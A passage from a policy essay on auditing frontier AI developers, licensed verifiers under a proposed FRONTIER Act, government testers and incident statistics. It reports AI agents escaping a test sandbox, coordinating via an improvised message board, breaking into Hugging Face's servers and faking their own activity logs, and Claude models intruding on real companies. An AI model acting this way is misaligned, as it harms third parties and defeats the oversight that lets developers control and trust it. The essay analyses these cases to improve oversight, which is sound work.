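| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
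| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Everything about all models, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
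| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Only the limited level was achievable when Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought high assurance might be possible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Several of them work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. They describe the costs as loose estimates, but $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, the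 threshold for California's stricter duties.

METR's October review would not reach even the limited level of assurance, because the reviewers relied entirely on a document. The review was still informative because experts can find weaknesses in an argument without access to the model. Verifying that the document is true requires at least moderate assurance, at which auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

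### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone could steal weights or training methods from an auditor's laptop, and an auditor who works for several developers could pass ideas from one to another. Privacy law protects some of the data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

Before a merger, a small "clean team" may examine a rival's confidential files in an isolated system and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would give it an unfair advantage. AI developers could protect their secrets in a similar way by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers. Auditors' test questions also need protection, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried software that hides the model from the tester and the tests from the developer,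 but only on small systems that no customer used.

If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records. Otherwise a developer could get a better audit result by hiding the worst evidence.

Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from an audit. Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers can see those conclusions but can't check all the reasoning behind them. A regulator could solve much of this problem by requiring auditors to give the regulator the full report and everyone else a redacted version.

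### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR five days before METR published its October review. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the goal is to close the gap between what the company understands about its systems and what evaluators understand.

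METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged legal information and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can complain publicly without revealing the redacted content.

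Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with only METR in the top one. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and don't need permission to publish. When a lowest-tier evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or the company refused permission. By mid-November, OpenAI also had what Mowshowitz's *AI #195* calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

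Giving outside auditors deeper access can uncover problems even before they review any records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, employees found a fourth incident in a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

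METR also sees an advantage in examining a whole company at regular intervals. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risks from AI agents that these companies used internally. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that the breadth and depth of its access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It considers periodic assessments much more promising for assessing misalignment than reviews of a single model at its public release, which can come after months of internal use.

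Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts such employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

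Gyges wrote this criticism in September, before Anthropic published its terms. METR's freedom to publish means Anthropic can no longer suppress a bad review, which answers part of the criticism but not the objection about authority. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings, and the regulator can order the bank to change. METR has to rely on publicity unless a law guarantees its access and obliges someone to act on its reports.

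The objection that the team is too small is also strong. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell welcomed the access but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. In Anthropic's enlarged search for incidents, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million records. Six people each reading one record a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 12 years to read them all. Anthropic had Claude review them instead. An outside team would also need AI to read on that scale, but if it used Claude, it would be relying on one of the models it was there to assess. It could use another company's model and check a random sample by hand.

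### How licensed verifiers would work

The FRONTIER Act would give outside assessors a legal right of access. It would also separate compliance audits, which would apply to large developers, from adequacy assessments, which licensed verifiers would carry out for very large ones.

1. The Commerce Department writes licensing rules, with a 180-day deadline, and licenses organizations that are technically qualified and independent of the developers they assess.
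2. Each very large developer chooses and hires one of them.
3. The verifier can examine unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. It may hire specialists, for example in biology, but remains responsible for their work.
4. It sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft that officials never see.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

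The summary from Rep. Trahan's office emphasizes records and assessments. The licensing rules should state that verifiers can also test the models, with and without safeguards. A verifier that could only read the developer's results would be in much the same position as METR was in October.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours competing verifiers because any technical standard Congress wrote into law would soon be out of date. Verifiers could update their methods without waiting for Congress, and a private market might attract engineers from AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Fathom, a nonprofit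 that developed and promotes the verification model, says the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field".

Competition works well when the customer wants a good product, but a developer may want an easy verifier. King argues that no developer would choose a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. A developer would have the same reasons to avoid a verifier that found many faults, since each fault takes time and money to fix. Only a handful of companies are likely to be large enough to need a verifier, and a verifier with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left.

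The threat of losing a licence would deter verifiers from being lenient less than it seems, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a strict verifier approves models with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient one approves models with a 1% chance. If each has one such model in use for five years, the strict verifier has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 95% chance. The Commerce Department could revoke a licence before any disaster if it learned that an approved model fell short, but someone would have to examine the model again. The department could arrange for government testers to repeat a sample of assessments, or have a developer plant known faults and count how many the verifier finds.

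Changing who chooses and pays the verifiers would help more. The Commerce Department could assign them to developers for fixed terms and pay them from a fee on the industry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and draw income from several clients. For high assurance, the auditor would have to be paid by someone other than the company under audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The FRONTIER Act's weaker version of this is a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are.

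The shortage of skilled people is harder to fix by law. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, was head of safety at the agency now called CAISI from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs safety at OpenAI (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). People with this much experience are rare, and most of them have worked for a developer. Requiring people to wait two years between working for a developer and auditing it would make auditors more independent, but they would return having missed several generations of models.

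Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Those powers would matter more than the number of competing verifiers, because even an excellent report achieves little if officials can't act on it.

### Government testers

CAISI and the UK's AISI have no clients to lose, so they lack the main reason for leniency. They can also run the same test on several companies' models, as AISI does with its simulated networks. But neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. King notes that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate, and proposes that it supply measurement methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

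Britain launched the task force that became AISI with £100 million in 2023, while Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the American institute in 2024. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. At $600,000 each, the top of the range for limited assurance, 30 reviews a year would cost $18 million. A budget of $100 million would therefore be enough for basic reviews of every major release, provided that CAISI could hire people whom developers can pay far more.

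Security clearances give government testers an advantage that private auditors would struggle to match. Cleared staff can compare a model's abilities with secret information about weapons and with foreign hackers' methods. A verifier without clearances couldn't examine the NSA's classified benchmark. But clearances take time to obtain and shrink an already small pool of candidates. AISI's clearances are British, so an American order like the one that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models could block its staff from a model they had planned to test.

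The public learns little from secret testing. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but chose not to publish it. Customers can't tell how well a model evaluated under the framework did, or what would have counted as doing badly. AISI has been more open, and published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during AISI's cyber tests. A regulator could keep the dangerous details secret and still publish which kinds of harm it tested for, how long it had to test and whether it asked for changes.

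Automated cyber tests fit easily into the 30 days that the voluntary American scheme allows. An audit that gives limited assurance might just fit, but one that gives moderate assurance takes months, as does a laboratory trial with novices. A regulator that wanted more than limited assurance would have to start long before the model was finished, by examining the company's security, test methods and decision-making during training. Testers could then spend the last month on tests that require the finished model.

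## Evidence from models in use

Most of a model's use happens after even a long audit has ended. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, told a summit in February that nobody can reliably predict most of the worrying incidents before release, according to Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026). Records of real use also avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, because a model serving a real customer has no test to recognize.

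A regulator could use incident reports, developers' usage logs, releases that begin with a few users, and comparisons with people who do the same work. All of these depend on somebody noticing when a model fails. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI took a week to notice that its agents had broken into another company.

### The Hugging Face break-in

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its products and tried to keep them off the internet. A research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release that model.

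The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and looked for the answers, which they thought Hugging Face might have. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found their improvised message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and the break-in did not improve their test scores.

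| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet during training | An internal OpenAI team notices around this time |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, and testing later resumes | The leaders of the response don't know how significant the agents' communication is |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI is unaware |
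| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it | The public doesn't know whose agent it was |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public learns the source |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a full report | The public learns of the warning signs in May |

OpenAI conceded in its report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of the agents' behaviour on the same day. They had agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Their analysis is therefore evidence about the models, and outsiders still rely mainly on OpenAI's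 own account of how the company performed.

### Whether the break-in counted as an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An official there told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

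The exclusion applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this deception fell outside the exclusion, though the state would still have to show that it revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

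An international monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, however, classed the case as an incident because a malfunction during testing directly led to an attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure (OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)).

A standard that covered only released models, or that didn't count testing as operation, would have missed the break-in. The agents were taking a test, but that made no difference to Hugging Face. A better definition of operation would include any run in which a model can affect people or systems outside the developer's control, including when it gains that ability by breaking out.

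The Office of Emergency Services reasonably argues that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Models constantly misbehave in tests designed to make them do so, and a regulator would be overwhelmed if it received every case. The developer could log failures that stay inside the test environment and report those that extend beyond it, whether or not they cause harm.

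In October, NIST, the NSA and the US federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for "control incidents". According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, these are significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or attacker. The definition fits the Hugging Face case well, but it leaves out misuse and prompt injection, so a regulator would need separate categories for those.

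California may also change its law. In November, a state report recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

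### Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

The public AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). If people used AI twice as much in 2025, recorded incidents per use fell by 22%. If use stayed the same but people became more likely to report failures, the true rate might not have changed. The counts can't show whether the failure rate changed, because nobody knows how many tasks AI systems performed or how many failures went unreported.

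Company disclosures have the same problem. In September, OpenAI started a programme for reporting misbehaviour at any stage of a model's life, even if it harmed nobody (The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026)). The first six reports included a case from October 2025. A count of incidents by announcement date would jump in September, more because of the new policy than because of the models. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's warning that the disclosures don't show how often its models misbehave. It also notes that the company acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

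A company with no reported incidents may not have looked for any. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins only after OpenAI did, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a regulator ranked developers by number of disclosures, it would penalize companies for searching their records.

A failure rate can mislead even when the number of trials is known. In July, the UK's AISI found unauthorized real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. In one of those runs, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards. The 8% is a real failure rate under those conditions, but it provides very little evidence about how customers' agents behave.

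There is no official count yet. In 2027, California will start publishing yearly anonymized summaries of the reports it receives under SB 53, according to ObjectSecurity's *CA SB 53*. The reports are confidential, and *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, accepts reports from developers and the public but gives no figures.

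A low number in the first summary would be hard to interpret. It could mean that models rarely cause serious harm, that the threshold is too high, or that companies aren't complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The summary would be much more useful if developers also had to report how many tasks their models performed, broken down by the models' permissions.

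### What aviation and car regulators collect

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't get the warning.

The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation that they report within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. People therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

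NASA warns that its reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because submitting them is voluntary. The reports are useful for finding out what can go wrong and why. Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian representative, complained that existing records of AI incidents don't explain what caused them.

AI has no equivalent of NASA's role. When a developer reports a near miss publicly, prosecutors and customers can see it too. California sued OpenAI in November, the same week that the state recommended wider reporting (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The lawsuit may well be justified, since Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but it gives other developers another reason to keep quiet about cases that harmed nobody. A confidential reporting channel that protected near misses, but not incidents that caused damage, would reduce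 that problem.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Its first batch of data on driver assistance, covering about ten months, listed 392 crashes, of which 273 involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted these figures for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove, so they don't show which company's cars were more dangerous. Tesla had many cars using such features, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically, so it learned of crashes that other manufacturers might never hear about.

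### What robotaxis can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also publishes how far its cars have driven. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

The researchers matched the cities and types of road, since driving conditions in San Francisco differ from those in rural Arizona. They also had to allow for crashes that human drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that roughly 60% of crashes that damage only property are not reported to the police. If robotaxis and people had the same number of these crashes, but the robotaxi company reported all of its own, the robotaxis would appear to have two and a half times as many. For injury crashes the unreported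 share is about 32%, so the error would be smaller.

These results are strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because they cover only about a fifth of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. Waymo's cars have driven much further since then. The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports are public, so other people can check much of the analysis.

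This comparison isn't available for AI agents, because no state records how often office workers delete the wrong files, and a "task" can be anything from renaming a document to rebuilding a payment system. A hospital or bank could create its own baseline by having reviewers check a sample of work without knowing whether a person or an agent did it. A human baseline would suit ordinary mistakes, but it makes little sense for helping terrorists, since even one instance would be unacceptable from an employee.

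### What usage logs can show

Developers that host their models already know how many tasks the models handle. Counting failures is harder, because customers don't report them all and automatic monitors miss some.

Comparing the results of two imperfect detection methods gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. For example, a monitor might flag 80 destructive actions by an agent in a month while customers report 50, with 20 actions on both lists. The monitor caught 20 of the 50 actions that customers reported, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all destructive actions, there were about 200 in total. The two lists contain 110 different actions, so both methods missed about 90.

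This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. But both probably catch obvious failures more easily than subtle ones, so the true total is likely higher than 200. A regulator could ask for the estimate as a minimum, together with a check of randomly chosen tasks.

Logs raise privacy problems, since they contain customers' conversations and files. Developers could send the regulator totals and let auditors examine a sample under confidentiality rules. Open-weight models pose a larger problem because the developer has no logs of what people do with a model on their own computers, so most of the evidence in this section is unavailable.

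### Staged release and the Utah pilot

In a staged release, a developer starts with few users or close supervision and relaxes the limits as evidence accumulates. A service expected to handle ten million tasks a day could begin with 1% of them, which would come to three million tasks in a month. If no failures occurred, and the developer would have noticed any that did, this would be enough to support a claim of fewer than one failure per million tasks.

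Utah is trying a small version of this in medicine. In a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

If there are no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the 3/*p* rule, where *p* is the number of patients, gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. No serious errors in all 500 would lower that upper limit to about 0.6%, which would still be compatible with almost 60 serious errors among the next 10,000 patients. One serious error in the first 500 would raise the upper limit to about 0.95%.

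The bound also assumes that the reviewing physician catches every serious error. If physicians missed half of them, the true limit would be about 1.2%. Physicians who have approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may read the 91st less carefully. Some problems don't appear in the prescription, such as a rash that the patient wrongly described as acne or an allergic reaction two weeks later, so someone has to follow up with patients too.

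Weekly sampling would detect a new problem slowly. If the AI served 1,000 patients a week, a physician checked 20 of them, and an update caused serious errors in 1% of cases, the physician would have an 18% chance of seeing an error each week. Finding the first one would take between five and six weeks on average, and by then more than 50 patients would have received a bad prescription. Checking more cases after every update would take little extra work and shorten the delay.

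The pilot is not reckless, because Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm most errors could do. The list probably protects patients more than the 500 reviews do. An error rate of 0.6% might be tolerable for these treatments, but it would be far too high for isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects.

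Staged release works less well against misuse, because the first users of a powerful model are often selected customers, few of whom are likely to be criminals. A first month without incidents at trusted hospitals shows little about what will happen when anyone can open an account. The developer would still need skilled testers to attack the model before the wider release.

### When evidence expires

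A clean record is evidence only about the system that produced it. Nolla could not fairly add 400 prescriptions from one model to 100 from its replacement and claim a bound of 0.6% for the replacement. Robotaxi figures have a similar weakness, because millions of miles may combine many software versions, and a good average can hide one bad release.

Starting again from zero after every small change would be wasteful, so a regulator could match the repeat work to the change.

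| What changes | What becomes doubtful | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Every measured failure rate | The same tests on both versions, then a new supervised period |
| Tools or permissions | How much harm a failure can do | Tests of the tasks that use the new access |
| The users | How common each kind of task is | Reviews of a sample from the new group |
| Methods of attack | How well safeguards hold | Attacks on the unchanged system |

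The last row needs a different trigger because the developer may not have changed anything. A new jailbreak posted online can invalidate a safeguard test from a few days earlier, so the developer has to monitor new attacks as well as its own updates.

Repairs also count as changes to a system. OpenAI fixed the system that its agents had disrupted in early July, and cybersecurity testing resumed. By July 8, the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. OpenAI had repaired the damage before it understood that its agents were cooperating to get around restrictions. After an incident, a regulator should ask for evidence that the developer found the cause, not just a test showing that the old route no longer works.

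### When the first failure comes too late

The main objection to relying on experience is that it requires failures, and the first failure could be a disaster, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because a model could have one while waiting for a better opportunity to act against its developer, or because no capable terrorist had tried to use it yet.

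Evidence from near misses partly addresses this objection. Some disasters have visible early stages, and an agent that escapes human control would probably have to get around smaller restrictions first. At OpenAI, agents reached the internet about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The gap between United's near miss and the TWA crash was roughly as long. Stopping the tests in May might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI now calls the break-in itself a warning shot, which is reasonable if developers treat it as a sign of what a more capable model could do.

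Biological misuse produces fewer warning signs. A developer can count the jailbreaks that get past its filters, but someone with laboratory training might get what they need from a series of questions that all look harmless. If that person uses an open-weight model, the developer won't see the questions at all. For dangers like this, evidence from use can disprove a safety claim but can do little to confirm it, so the case for release has to rest on capability and safeguard tests done beforehand.

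*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out California's law, warns that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It favours laws that generate evidence for later rules. That is a good reason to collect reports of near misses now, but the reports help only if they reach people who can act on them. In May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents getting online, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know how much that mattered. A regulator could require each developer to name someone who receives every such report and has the authority to stop a training run or a test the same day.
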